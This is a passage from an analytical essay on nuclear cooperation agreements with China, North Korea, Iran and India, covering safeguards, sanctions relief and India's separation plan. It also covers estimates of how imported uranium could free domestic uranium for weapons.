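The agreement was due to expire at the end of 2015, and President Barack Obama negotiated a 30-year successor with stronger checks. It relied on IAEA safeguards, which China had accepted voluntarily since 1989, and set out what each side could examine if it doubted those safeguards. The governments would also exchange information each year on by-products such as tritium, and keep lists of technologies and companies approved in advance. In return, China received advance permission to enrich American uranium to just under 20% and to reprocess American fuel at plants open or eligible for inspection.

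The case for renewal was partly commercial. A law firm that represented the nuclear industry estimated that the Westinghouse contracts directly supported 8,000 American jobs. China was building 23 reactors, more than any other country, in addition to the 26 it already operated. Supporters argued that American designs would make its reactors safer and help reduce carbon emissions. Officials also argued that an agreement would make it easier to manage the risk of China diverting the technology to military programmes.

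Christopher Ford, who ran the State Department's nonproliferation bureau from 2018 to 2021, thinks this last argument turned out badly. In an article for a diplomats' magazine, *Negotiating Nuclear Security* (2026), he recalls that Chinese army hackers had stolen reactor designs from Westinghouse. The Obama administration indicted them in 2014 but renewed the agreement a year later. Ford says it then emerged that China was using Western reactor design software to develop reactors for its navy. In October 2018 the Trump administration imposed much stricter export rules, under which it would refuse many kinds of transfer by default. Ford calls this the "opening salvo" of a wider policy of denying technology to China, which soon extended to Huawei.

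China's foreign ministry had already denied similar accusations from Ford in July 2018 (Majumdar 2018). Ford helped make the policy and offers no evidence for the software charge in the article, so outsiders cannot easily judge it. The charge is plausible, though, because the American government's assessment of the 2015 agreement had warned that China was using foreign technology and civil–military integration to modernise its forces, and that American technology needed close tracking. Ford also quotes Obama's assurance that the agreement would not be an "unreasonable risk" to security. Kerr and Nikitin explain that the law requires presidents to use those words for every 123 agreement, so they are weak evidence of what Obama believed.

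Mark Hibbs, a specialist in nuclear trade, argued the other side in *Military-Civil Fusion and China's Nuclear Program* (2021), his testimony to a congressional commission. He pointed out that China already had enough plutonium and enrichment capacity to enlarge its arsenal significantly without foreign technology or its power reactors. It had little reason to violate an agreement to get material it could make itself. The Congressional Research Service had argued much the same in 2015, partly because it expected China to keep its arsenal small. That forecast was wrong, as outside estimates of the arsenal rose from about 250 warheads in 2015 to about 600 by 2025. But there is no public evidence that American reactors or fuel contributed to the increase.

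Ford and Hibbs can both be right, because they mostly discuss different things. Safeguards account for nuclear material, and nobody has shown that any went missing. The designs and software that China allegedly took for its military can be copied without affecting the count of nuclear material. By 2018 the United States also had less to withhold, because its companies had already handed over much of the technology and Hibbs expected China to need foreign suppliers less and less.

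### North Korea: a monitored freeze in return for reactors

North Korea joined the Nonproliferation Treaty in 1985, when the Soviet Union was offering it power reactors, but did not accept comprehensive safeguards until 1992. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on one occasion, but the IAEA's chemical analysis indicated that it had separated plutonium several times. When the agency asked to see two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty, though it suspended the withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect.

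In the spring of 1994 North Korea unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from its small reactor at Yongbyon. They contained 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium, or at least three significant quantities. The Clinton administration pressed for sanctions and considered bombing the site. Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June and found North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, willing to negotiate. In October the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework.

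The United States agreed to arrange two light-water reactors of about 1,000 megawatts each, with a target date of 2003, and to supply 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was running. It also promised formal assurances against nuclear attack and a gradual move to normal relations. North Korea agreed to freeze the Yongbyon reactor, its reprocessing plant and two much larger reactors it was building, and to dismantle them all once the new reactors were complete.

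The new reactors would also produce plutonium, but they ran on enriched fuel, which North Korea would have to import. Operators would also have to shut the reactors down to refuel them, which inspectors can easily notice. According to the Congressional Research Service, no country has used reactors of this type to make plutonium for its weapons.

IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon to monitor the freeze with seals and cameras, and American technicians helped pack the fuel rods into canisters. The inspectors had no general right to search the rest of the country. North Korea also did not have to comply fully with its safeguards, and so resolve the dispute over its past plutonium production, until much of the first reactor was complete, just before the key nuclear components arrived. When American intelligence suspected an underground nuclear site at Kumchang-ri, the United States spent months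 negotiating a visit and gave food aid. An American team visited in May 1999 and found empty tunnels.

Both sides fell behind schedule. South Korea and Japan were to pay most of the project's $4.6 billion cost through a consortium with the United States. North Korea spent months objecting to a South Korean reactor model. It caused further delays in 1996, when one of its submarines ran aground while landing agents in South Korea, and in 1998, when it fired a rocket over Japan. In Washington, Republicans won control of Congress weeks after the signing and disliked paying for the oil, which often arrived late. The United States did not ease its trade sanctions substantially until 2000. Workers poured the first concrete for a reactor in August 2002, when the project was originally supposed to be nearly finished.

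By then American intelligence had concluded that North Korea was secretly acquiring centrifuges with help from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. The American envoy James Kelly raised this in Pyongyang in October 2002. The Americans said that North Korean officials admitted to an enrichment programme. North Korea denied that they had. The terms of the freeze did not mention enrichment, but the framework committed North Korea to implement an earlier agreement with South Korea that prohibited it.

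The consortium stopped the oil shipments in November. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003 and began to reprocess the 8,000 rods. It tested a bomb in October 2006, a few months after the consortium gave up on the reactors.

Under the freeze, Yongbyon produced no plutonium for eight years. North Korea never finished the two larger reactors, which by American estimates could have made enough plutonium for about 30 bombs a year. It is hard to think of another nuclear agreement that prevented so much in exchange for only some oil and a construction site. But the freeze did not cover any plutonium North Korea had separated before 1992, or the centrifuges, which were somewhere else. It is still unclear how far enrichment had progressed by 2002. American intelligence officials later became less certain that it had reached production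 scale, but in 2010 North Korea showed the American scientist Siegfried Hecker a hall with what it said were 2,000 working centrifuges.

Critics of the framework conclude that North Korea never meant to keep its word. Defenders argue that the United States should have confronted North Korea over enrichment while keeping the freeze. The defenders have the better case on the narrow question of bombs, because North Korea had usable plutonium within months of the freeze ending, while its centrifuges would have taken years to produce material for a bomb.

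Electricity was probably not North Korea's main motive. Its grid was too small and unreliable to run a 1,000-megawatt reactor safely, and nobody had agreed to pay for a new one. The oil was a useful but modest benefit. North Korea had recently lost Soviet support and come close to war with the United States, so better relations with Washington were arguably worth more to it than electricity or oil. A reactor project that would keep Americans involved for a decade was a way to build those relations. The threat of sanctions and bombing must have mattered too, though no one can say how much.

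### Iran: numerical limits in return for sanctions relief

In July 2015 Iran reached an agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. The six countries mainly offered Iran relief from the sanctions that had cut its oil exports roughly in half. Reactors had been the main offer to China and North Korea, but were not the main offer to Iran because Russia had already built one there, at Bushehr.

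An annex on civil nuclear cooperation did offer technology. Other countries would help Iran rebuild a heavy-water reactor at Arak so that it would produce less plutonium, convert part of the underground enrichment plant at Fordow to making isotopes for medicine and industry, and set up a nuclear safety centre. American companies could contribute little, because most American sanctions on trade with Iran remained.

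Iran accepted limits that inspectors could measure:

- enrichment to no more than 3.67% uranium-235, for 15 years;
- a stock of no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium gas, or about 203 kilograms of uranium, for 15 years;
- about 5,000 centrifuges enriching uranium, out of some 19,000 installed, for 10 years;
- no reprocessing, for 15 years.

The permitted stock contained about 7 kilograms of uranium-235, less than a third of the IAEA's "significant quantity" for highly enriched uranium. American officials calculated that the limits together would lengthen the time Iran needed to produce material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year.

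The negotiators had learned from North Korea's secret centrifuges. Iran agreed to apply the Additional Protocol, and the IAEA could monitor its centrifuge workshops for 20 years and its uranium mills for 25. So to run a secret enrichment plant, Iran would have needed secret sources of both centrifuges and uranium. If Iran refused inspectors access to a suspicious site, a procedure would settle the dispute within 24 days.

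The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits, apart from twice holding slightly too much heavy water. President Donald Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018, objecting that the limits would expire and that the agreement did not cover Iran's missiles or armed allies. The United States restored its sanctions and threatened foreign companies that bought Iranian oil.

Iran kept to the limits for about another year and then exceeded them in steps. It passed the limits on its uranium stockpile and enrichment level in July 2019, then began enriching to 20% in January 2021 and to 60% that April. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol. By June 2025 it had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%. This contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities, which is consistent with the IAEA director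 general's warning that it could be enough for ten bombs.

This sequence is good evidence that sanctions relief, rather than the technology, kept Iran within the limits. Iran abandoned them only after the relief disappeared, even though Russia continued to fuel Bushehr throughout and the United States at first allowed work under the civil annex to continue. The evidence is not conclusive, because sanctions were not Iran's only grievance. Iran raised enrichment to 20% after the assassination of its leading nuclear weapons scientist, and to 60% within days of sabotage at its main enrichment plant. In 2015 Iran had also gained American acceptance that it would enrich uranium at all, which it valued highly.

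### Iran after the wars of 2025 and 2026

On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning, and the United States later joined in. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The figure of 440.9 kilograms for Iran's uranium stockpile dates from the day the bombing began, and the IAEA cannot establish the stockpile's current size or location, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026).

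The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. On 18 June Iran and the United States signed a memorandum meant to end the war, and reactors were no longer the main incentive offered to Iran. American officials told journalists that the draft required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium and the United States to waive sanctions without permanently ending them, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026).

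The two governments had 60 days to negotiate a final agreement, but were fighting again within three weeks. The United States said it was responding to Iranian attacks on merchant ships. Each government accused the other of breaking the memorandum first, according to the Chinese state agency Xinhua's *Is the U.S.-Iran memorandum of understanding still alive?* (2026). Talks later resumed but had stalled over the uranium stockpile by 21 November, Webindia123 reported in *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026).

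Iran has told the IAEA that it cannot discuss monitoring while the American president threatens to attack its nuclear facilities, and it wants guarantees that nobody will misuse what the agency learns, according to AP's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). AP also reports that inspectors have visited only Bushehr since the June 2025 war, most recently in September 2026. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that the United States and three European governments accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran's legal duty to accept safeguards doesn't depend on whether it feels safe. Still, a government that expects an attack has a reason not to tell inspectors where its most valuable material is, and it would have the same reason not to disclose the location of a data centre.

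### When a government abandons its promise

The Agreed Framework and the 2015 agreement were political commitments rather than treaties. A president could make them without the Senate's consent, and a later president or Congress could undo them almost as easily. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators warned Iran of this in an open letter, months before the agreement was finished.

A legally binding agreement offers more protection, but perhaps not much more. The 1985 agreement with China was binding, yet Congress prevented any trade under it for more than 12 years. According to press summaries from 1984, the United States had also promised not to use its consent rights to hold back China's nuclear industry out of commercial rivalry. In 2018 the United States restricted the trade through its export rules while leaving the agreement in force. The official reason was military diversion, but a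 Chinese negotiator could reasonably worry that nothing would stop a future administration from finding another.

The 2015 agreement gave Iran a weaker remedy for violations than it gave the other parties. If Iran cheated, any of them could bring back the United Nations sanctions, and Russia and China could not veto this. Britain, France and Germany did so in September 2025. Iran's only remedy for an American violation was to stop keeping its own commitments. The European governments set up a company to help Iran trade without dollars, but it completed only one known transaction. When President Joe Biden tried to revive the agreement in 2021 and 2022, Iran asked for a guarantee that no later president would withdraw. Biden could not give one, because under American law only a treaty could bind his successors on such a matter, and presidents have withdrawn from treaties too.

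The risk depends on what the parties exchange. The United States could restore sanctions on Iran with a signature, and it could leave North Korea with an unfinished reactor, but it could not take back the designs that Westinghouse had transferred to China. Iran could rebuild its stock of uranium in a few years. In a chip agreement, the risk for each chip would pass from the buyer to the seller on delivery.

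Small steps reduce what either side can lose at once. The Agreed Framework was divided into steps, but they were too large. North Korea had to wait years for a reactor, and the United States just as long for an account of the plutonium, so both had time to change their minds before the most important exchange. Delivering chips monthly or quarterly, after each completed inspection, would leave less time for this, but it would not help in a dispute like the one in 2002, which was about something the inspectors had no right to see.

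## 2005–2008: The US–India agreement

The United States wanted to keep North Korea and Iran from getting nuclear weapons, but India already had them. It had tested five more devices in May 1998 and by 2006 probably had at least 40 warheads. Between 2005 and 2008, the United States and India negotiated an agreement that let India buy reactors and uranium abroad while it kept making weapons in facilities closed to inspectors. In return, India opened more of its civilian programme to the IAEA.

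### What each government wanted

President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced the exchange in Washington on 18 July 2005, in the *Joint Statement by President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh*. Bush promised to ask Congress to change American law and to ask other suppliers to change their rules, so that India could take part fully in civil nuclear trade. Singh promised that India would:

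- separate its civilian facilities from its military ones and voluntarily place the civilian ones under safeguards;
- sign an Additional Protocol for the civilian facilities;
- continue its voluntary halt to nuclear tests;
- work with the United States towards a treaty to stop producing material for weapons;
- keep enrichment and reprocessing technology from countries that lacked it, and follow the export rules of the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

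Only the first two promises required India to do much that was new. By March 2006, the Indian government was saying it had already fulfilled the others.

India urgently needed uranium. Its reactors ran at 90% of capacity in 2002–03 but only 76% two years later, according to the Congressional Research Service, because its mines could not produce enough. "The truth is, we were desperate," an Indian official told the BBC soon after the announcement. India also wanted recognition. Since 1974 most suppliers had refused to sell it nuclear technology, and the joint statement promised it the same "benefits and advantages" as other countries with advanced nuclear programmes. When the suppliers changed their rules, Singh welcomed the end of India's "decades long isolation" (*Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group*, 2008).

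Officially, Washington wanted to help India grow with cleaner energy and to bring it closer to the nonproliferation system. The larger aim was a strategic partnership, partly with China in mind. The joint statement does not mention China, but Henry Sokolski, who ran a nonproliferation research centre, reports in *Gauging U.S.-Indian Strategic Cooperation* (2007) that important supporters wanted India to build up its nuclear missile forces as a counterweight to China. He doubted that India would act as one, since it had just announced military and nuclear cooperation with China.

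This aim helps explain why the United States accepted terms that did little to limit India's arsenal. If some of the agreement's supporters saw a stronger Indian arsenal as an advantage, they had little reason to insist on a cap. Perkovich (2005) wrote in *Faulty Promises* that the United States wanted the world to accept India as a responsible owner of nuclear weapons. The United States would be unlikely to offer such lenient terms to a buyer it regards as a rival.

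### The separation plan

India and the United States then had to agree on which facilities were civilian. India had developed its weapons within its power programme, and its civilian and military work still shared laboratories, fuel plants and staff. The Bush administration asked India to open all its power reactors to inspection or stop making material for weapons. India refused both, according to *Questions Linger about India's Safeguards* (2008) by Dean Rust, who had worked on nonproliferation in the American government for 35 years.

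The negotiators settled the terms on 2 March 2006, during Bush's visit to New Delhi. Boese points out in *Bush, Singh Advance Nuclear Deal* that the terms largely matched India's position before the visit. India's Ministry of External Affairs published them in *Implementation of the India-United States Joint Statement of July 18, 2005*. India would place 14 of its 22 power reactors, counting those under construction, under safeguards by 2014, raising the inspected share of capacity from 19% to 65%.

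Those percentages make the concession look larger than it was. Inspectors already visited four of the 14 reactors, and Russia was building two more at Kudankulam under a contract that required inspections. The plan therefore added eight reactors of 220 megawatts each. The 19% includes only reactors operating in 2006. If all reactors under construction are included, inspectors would have covered about 39% of capacity without the plan and 65% with it.

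India kept the other eight power reactors outside safeguards, along with its enrichment plants and Dhruva, a reactor that made plutonium for weapons. As before, inspectors could enter one reprocessing plant, at Tarapur, but only while it was handling fuel from inspected reactors. India promised that in 2010 it would close CIRUS, the reactor that made the plutonium for its 1974 test. Canada had wanted inspectors there instead. The civilian list also included nine research institutes with little or no nuclear material to inspect, among them a cancer hospital and a mathematics institute.

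The most important omission was probably the fast breeder programme. A breeder reactor can make more plutonium than it uses. Its core burns plutonium, and spare neutrons turn uranium in a surrounding "blanket" into new plutonium, which is well suited to weapons. India was building a 500-megawatt prototype at Kalpakkam. The physicists Zia Mian, A. H. Nayyar, R. Rajaraman and M. V. Ramana estimated that it could produce about 130 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium a year, four times as much as India was then making.

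American officials especially wanted the breeder reactors inspected, but the separation plan excluded these reactors on the grounds that the technology was still at the research stage. Anil Kakodkar, who headed India's Atomic Energy Commission, said more frankly that the breeder programme could not go on the civilian list because India needed it for both long-term energy security and its nuclear deterrent.

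India also kept the power to decide which facilities counted as "civilian". It would list a facility only if inspections would not harm national security, and it could leave out a purely civilian facility on a military site. All future civilian reactors would come under safeguards, but India had the "sole right" to decide which ones were civilian. Nicholas Burns, the chief American negotiator, acknowledged that India could build new reactors for weapons, though he expected most of the growth to be civilian. Singh assured Parliament that there would be "no capping of our strategic program".

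The 65% was therefore a forecast rather than a limit. India expected the share to rise because imported reactors would be subject to inspections. But the share could also fall without India breaching the agreement, if India built enough reactors and classified them as military. In effect, India had accepted item-specific safeguards on more items.

India did make one important concession by agreeing to safeguards "in perpetuity". It had wanted the same arrangement as the five recognised weapon states, which can remove facilities from their safeguards lists. American officials refused, arguing that inspections India could end at will would not satisfy the United States' duty under the Nonproliferation Treaty not to help any country outside those five make nuclear weapons. On paper, the permanent safeguards were stricter than anything China has accepted for its own civilian reactors.

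### How the agreement was approved

American law had required comprehensive safeguards for such exports since 1978, so Congress had to make an exception, which it did with the Hyde Act of 2006. The House passed its first version by 359 votes to 68 and the Senate passed its own by 85 to 12, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-India Nuclear Cooperation*. Bush signed the final act on 18 December 2006.

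The Hyde Act let the president waive the rule on comprehensive safeguards only after India had concluded a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, given the agency a list of its civilian facilities and made substantial progress on an Additional Protocol. The Nuclear Suppliers Group also had to agree to an exception. If India tested another nuclear device, American exports would stop. Congress included several statements of policy in the act, including that if the United States ended its nuclear exports to India, it should try to stop other countries' exports too. Bush said in a signing statement that his approval of the act did not mean he was adopting those statements as US foreign policy.

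The two governments published their 123 agreement in August 2007, in the U.S. Department of State's *U.S and India Release Text of 123 Agreement*. They affirmed that it would not affect either side's uninspected nuclear activities. The United States also consented in principle to India reprocessing American fuel, an advance consent it had given very few buyers. Before reprocessing any, India would have to build a new plant under IAEA safeguards and agree on procedures with the United States.

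The agreement then stalled in India for almost a year. Singh's government depended on Communist and other left-wing parties, which feared that the agreement would tie India to American foreign policy. They withdrew their support in July 2008, when the government moved ahead with a safeguards agreement at the IAEA. Singh narrowly survived a vote of confidence, and the IAEA's board approved the safeguards agreement on 1 August.

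The next decision required unanimous agreement among the 45 members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The United States and India wanted a "clean" exception with no new conditions. Several governments wanted at least an automatic end to trade if India conducted another nuclear test. Squassoni (2008), in *Frequently Asked Questions about India and Nuclear Trade*, considered such a condition highly likely. The group reached a decision after two rounds of talks in Vienna. In a statement, the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, which opposed the exception, accused the United States of "strong-arm pressure" on six governments that had objected.

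On 6 September the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2008) agreed to exempt India from its rule on comprehensive safeguards. Members could sell to India's inspected civilian facilities, but the usual restraint on enrichment and reprocessing technology still applied. The exemption was based on India's voluntary promises, including its halt to nuclear testing, but did not state what would happen if India broke them. Any member could call for consultations under a paragraph of the group's general guidelines that mentions nuclear explosions and allows but does not require suppliers to end their trade.

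This decision reduced American leverage more than any other. The Hyde Act covered only American exports, so Russia and France could now sell to India without the act's conditions. Howard Berman, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had anticipated this problem in August, when he wrote that it would be "incomprehensible" for the administration to seek an exception that did not match the Hyde Act.

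Congress still had to approve the 123 agreement, and Squassoni calculated in August that it did not have time. The law required two review periods totalling 90 days of continuous session, and only about 15 remained before the planned adjournment. Congress could pass a special law to skip the wait, but Squassoni thought this highly unlikely, as it had never done so for a nuclear agreement. India was also unlikely to hand over its list of facilities until it was sure of approval, but Congress was supposed to see evidence of the list before approving the agreement.

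Congress passed the special law within eight weeks, by 298 votes to 117 in the House and 86 to 13 in the Senate. The *Official text of U.S. legislation ratifying civil nuclear deal with India* (2008) sets aside the normal review but keeps the agreement subject to the Hyde Act. Congress approved the agreement before India had filed its list, but allowed no export licences for reactors or fuel until the safeguards agreement was in force and India had filed a list consistent with the separation plan. The two governments signed on 10 October 2008, and the agreement took effect on 6 December.

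### Whether India could end the inspections

The agreement left much unsettled, including whether safeguards would be permanent. The US administration had promised Congress safeguards in perpetuity, while Singh had told India's Parliament that India would have a right to take "corrective measures" if its fuel supplies were interrupted. Each government found support for its position in the IAEA's *Agreement between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2009).

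The operative articles support the American reading. Safeguards on a listed facility end only after India and the IAEA jointly decide that it is no longer usable for nuclear work relevant to safeguards. The agreement itself lasts until safeguards have ended on everything it covers or both parties agree to terminate it, and India has no right to withdraw by giving notice.

The preamble, however, calls access to foreign fuel an "essential basis" of India's consent to safeguards, and says India may take "corrective measures" to keep its civilian reactors running if foreign supplies stop. The agreement does not define these measures. American officials admitted privately that they did not know what the words meant, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Issues in US-India Nuclear Cooperation*. Squassoni thought they obviously referred to taking Indian-built reactors out of safeguards and running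 them on Indian uranium.

At the board meeting on 1 August, the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, said that the agency's safeguards were of "indefinite duration" rather than perpetual. The two phrases are close in meaning. Rust explains that "in perpetuity" meant only that safeguards would last as long as the equipment or material remained useful for nuclear purposes, and the agreement's articles provide the same. The substantive disagreement was over whether a loss of fuel could release India earlier. ElBaradei encouraged India's view that it could by calling the preamble an integral part of the agreement. He also mentioned the principle in international law that a fundamental change of circumstances may end an obligation.

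The American reading is legally stronger. A preamble can help to interpret an article, but it would be odd for an undefined phrase there to cancel detailed rules on termination. Squassoni also distinguishes imports from Indian-built reactors. India could not take imported reactors and fuel out of safeguards on its own, because its supplier contracts also required inspections. The plutonium in spent imported fuel would stay under safeguards too. The dispute therefore mainly concerned the eight Indian-built reactors that the separation plan had added to safeguards, which were the main US gain.

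India also controlled when the inspections began. The safeguards agreement named no facilities when the IAEA's board approved it, and its annex was an empty table. India would file its list once it decided that conditions were suitable, and each facility would come under safeguards when India notified the agency. If India later broke the rules, the board could ask it to correct the violation and then impose the agency's ordinary penalties, which had already proved weak in other cases.

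### Fuel guarantees and the next test

After the dispute over Tarapur, India worried that the United States might cut off its fuel again, so it obtained four assurances. The United States would write its commitment to reliable supply into the 123 agreement, help India seek a fuel agreement with the IAEA, and support an Indian reserve large enough to cover any disruption over the lifetime of its reactors. If supplies were still disrupted, the United States and India would gather friendly countries such as Russia, France and Britain to restore them. According to the Carnegie Endowment, no other 123 agreement contained such guarantees.

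The reserve mattered most because it could remove a fuel supplier's usual leverage, the threat of an embargo. The ten heavy-water reactors on India's civilian list needed about 300 tonnes of uranium a year, so 9,000 tonnes would have kept them running for 30 years. Congress noticed the problem and stated in the Hyde Act that the reserve should not exceed reasonable operating needs. In September 2008 Bush told Congress that the fuel assurances were political commitments and not legally binding, though Indian ministers had described them differently.

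The most likely reason for an embargo was another Indian nuclear test. American law required exports to stop in that case, although the president could waive the requirement. The 123 agreement does not mention tests. Either government could end it for any reason with a year's notice, but the two first had to consider whether a changed security situation or another country's actions had caused the events that prompted the termination. India could therefore argue, for example, that it had only responded to a test by Pakistan.

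The two governments described these terms differently. A State Department spokesman said that all cooperation would end if India tested. Singh told Parliament that the agreement did not affect India's right to test "in any way". Both statements could be true, since India could test and the United States could then stop selling. But the two governments had left room for a serious dispute over what each would owe the other after a test. The United States could ask for its reactors and fuel back, but the Carnegie Endowment's analysts thought it might be able to do so only during the year of notice.

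The agreement's ambiguity about the consequences of an Indian nuclear test helped both leaders. Bush needed approval from a Congress that insisted on penalties for a test, while Singh needed support from a Parliament that would not accept any. A clearer text would probably have failed in one of them. But the ambiguity also makes the parties' obligations least clear after a test, when they would most need to know them.

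### A limited Additional Protocol

India promised to sign an Additional Protocol, which suggested that it would accept the IAEA's strongest safeguards. In most countries, such a protocol requires the government to report on its uranium mines, heavy-water production and fuel-cycle research, and inspectors use these reports and their wider access to look for undeclared nuclear activities.

The IAEA's Additional Protocol helps inspectors look for undeclared nuclear activity. This makes sense where all nuclear activity is supposed to be peaceful, because an undeclared enrichment plant is then evidence of cheating. India was allowed to have undeclared plants, so finding one would have shown only that India had a weapons programme, which everybody knew. From the beginning, India offered a protocol only for its civilian facilities. The version the IAEA's board approved in 2009 mainly requires reports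 on India's nuclear exports and practical help for inspectors, such as visas. It leaves out the standard protocol's requirements to report on mining and research, and inspectors' right to visit additional sites.

The reports on exports are still somewhat useful because they help the IAEA notice if another country is secretly buying nuclear equipment, but they don't cover what India does at home.

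### How imported uranium could help make weapons

An inspector at an Indian power station could check that no imported uranium went into a bomb. Critics argued that India would not need to divert any, because the imports would free its own uranium for weapons, a problem known as fungibility.

The four physicists who had examined the breeder, two from India and two from Pakistan, tried to measure the effect. They published their analysis as *Fissile Materials in South Asia* (2006) and in a chapter of Sokolski's volume. They began with India's own supply. Its mill could process about 2,000 tonnes of ore a day, 300 days a year. If the ore contained 0.05% uranium, the yearly output was:

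2,000 × 300 × 0.0005 = 300 tonnes of uranium

This was an upper estimate, because India had already used its better ore. At an ore grade of 0.03%, which the physicists thought possible, the output would be only 180 tonnes.

India needed about 475 tonnes of uranium a year. Power reactors that ran on domestic uranium would use 430 tonnes if they operated at 80% of capacity. The CIRUS and Dhruva reactors, which made plutonium for weapons, used 35 tonnes, and the enrichment programme used 10. India was covering the shortfall from an old stockpile, which the physicists expected to run out by 2007.

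The agreement would allow India to import fuel for the eight newly inspected reactors and for two older ones at Rajasthan that were already under inspection but still ran on Indian uranium. The ten reactors needed about 300 tonnes a year, as much as all of India's mines produced. But India could not devote all 300 tonnes to weapons without shutting down other power stations, because its eight uninspected reactors would still depend on domestic uranium. How much it could spare for weapons also depended on whether it could open a planned mine at Nalgonda, in the south, which might yield 150 to 200 tonnes a year.

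The table shows the balance after 2014, when all ten reactors would be under safeguards. The surplus in the last row comes from the physicists, and the other rows are calculated from their figures.

| Situation after 2014 | Domestic supply (tonnes a year) | Demand for domestic uranium | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No imports, no new mine | 300 | 675 | −375 |
| No imports, new mine | 450–500 | 675 | −225 to −175 |
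| Imports, no new mine | 300 | 375 | −75 |
| Imports and new mine | 450–500 | 375 | +75 to +125 |

India would have a surplus only with both the imports and the mine. Even without a surplus, the imports would reduce the shortage by 300 tonnes, and India could decide how to divide the remaining shortage between electricity and weapons.

India could turn a surplus into bombs by running one of its uninspected power reactors differently. Operators normally leave fuel in a reactor for as long as it produces heat efficiently. During that time, some of the plutonium in it turns into heavier isotopes that make weapon design harder. If they remove the fuel after about a seventh of the usual time, the plutonium is weapons-grade. Operators of a heavy-water reactor can do this because they can change the fuel without shutting the reactor down.

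However, the reactor then needs about seven times as much uranium. A 220-megawatt reactor would use 222 tonnes a year instead of 32 and would produce 150 to 200 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium. A surplus of 75 to 125 tonnes would cover 40% to 66% of the extra 190 tonnes. At the lower rate of 150 kilograms for a full year, this would yield roughly 60 to 100 kilograms of plutonium, the range Mian and colleagues report.

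If a simple bomb takes 5 kilograms of plutonium, as the estimate assumes, this would be enough for 12 to 20 bombs a year. CIRUS and Dhruva together made about 32 kilograms a year, enough for six. The estimate describes what India could do rather than what it planned, and India might not have reached that output. The reactor's refuelling machines would have to work much faster than their designers intended, and people living near the proposed uranium mines opposed the mining. However, the unused uranium in the lightly used fuel could replace some fresh fuel in other reactors, which would reduce the extra demand from 190 tonnes to about 130.

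K. Subrahmanyam, an influential Indian strategist who had headed the government's National Security Advisory Board, had the same idea. In December 2005 he argued that India should classify as many power reactors as possible as civilian, so that they could run on imported fuel and India could save its own uranium for weapons.

Subrahmanyam's argument shows why the share of reactors under inspection is a flawed measure of the agreement. Only inspected reactors could use imported fuel, so each reactor India added to the civilian list freed more Indian uranium. If India had listed 20 reactors instead of 14, inspectors would have monitored more plutonium, but the weapons programme could also have had more uranium.

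### The answer from the agreement's defenders

Ashley Tellis, who advised the Bush administration on India, dismissed the objection as a "petty canard". His *Atoms for War?* (2006) argued that India neither wanted the largest possible arsenal nor lacked the uranium to build one. India was separating only 24 to 40 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium a year, far less than it could. Tellis estimated that if India used a quarter of the core of each of its eight uninspected reactors to make weapons plutonium, it could build more than 2,000 additional bombs. All its reactors together would then need at most about 35,700 tonnes of uranium over their remaining lives, and he put India's reserves at 78,000 tonnes. He attributed the uranium shortage at the time to a lack of mines and mills, which India was already expanding.

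Other estimates of India's reserves range from 50,000 to 95,500 tonnes, and even the lowest exceeds what Tellis says India would need. The weakness in this argument is that it compares reserves with demand over several decades, while India's problem in 2006 was its yearly production. Mian and colleagues instead compare production with demand in a single year. If India opened Nalgonda and a second planned mine, at Kadapa, it could produce 700 to 750 tonnes a year and meet all its needs without imports. How long the shortage would last therefore depended on local politics as much as geology.

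Tellis's other point is stronger. CIRUS and Dhruva needed only 35 tonnes of uranium a year, less than an eighth of what India mined. A government that cared most about weapons could always supply those two reactors first and leave its power stations short of fuel. It could even have used a power reactor to make weapons plutonium without importing uranium, but the extra 190 tonnes needed would have taken the fuel from about six other reactors of the same size. Those six made up around 40% of India's nuclear capacity, though only about 1% of its total electricity capacity. India could have accepted that loss if it had felt seriously threatened, but it would have been an expensive and unpopular way to make plutonium.

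So imports reduced the electricity India would have to give up for each bomb, though it could have built a larger arsenal without them. How much this mattered depended on whether the loss of electricity was what had restrained India. Tellis's evidence that India was not using its full capacity suggests that it was not the main restraint. But that evidence comes from a time of uranium shortage, and a government may well want more bombs when each one means giving up less electricity.

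The defenders also argued that some inspection was better than none. Under Secretary of State Burns said the agreement brought a degree of oversight that had been impossible for three decades. The critics' own figures partly support this. Mian and colleagues calculated that the separation plan would cut India's production of uninspected plutonium from about 2,000 kilograms a year in 2007 to 1,250 after 2014. Most of this was less suitable for weapons than the plutonium from CIRUS and Dhruva, but still usable. But India already had 11.5 tonnes of such plutonium in uninspected spent fuel, enough for more than 1,000 bombs, and the agreement left all of it outside safeguards. With a stock that large, it would have been a long time before slower production limited India's arsenal.

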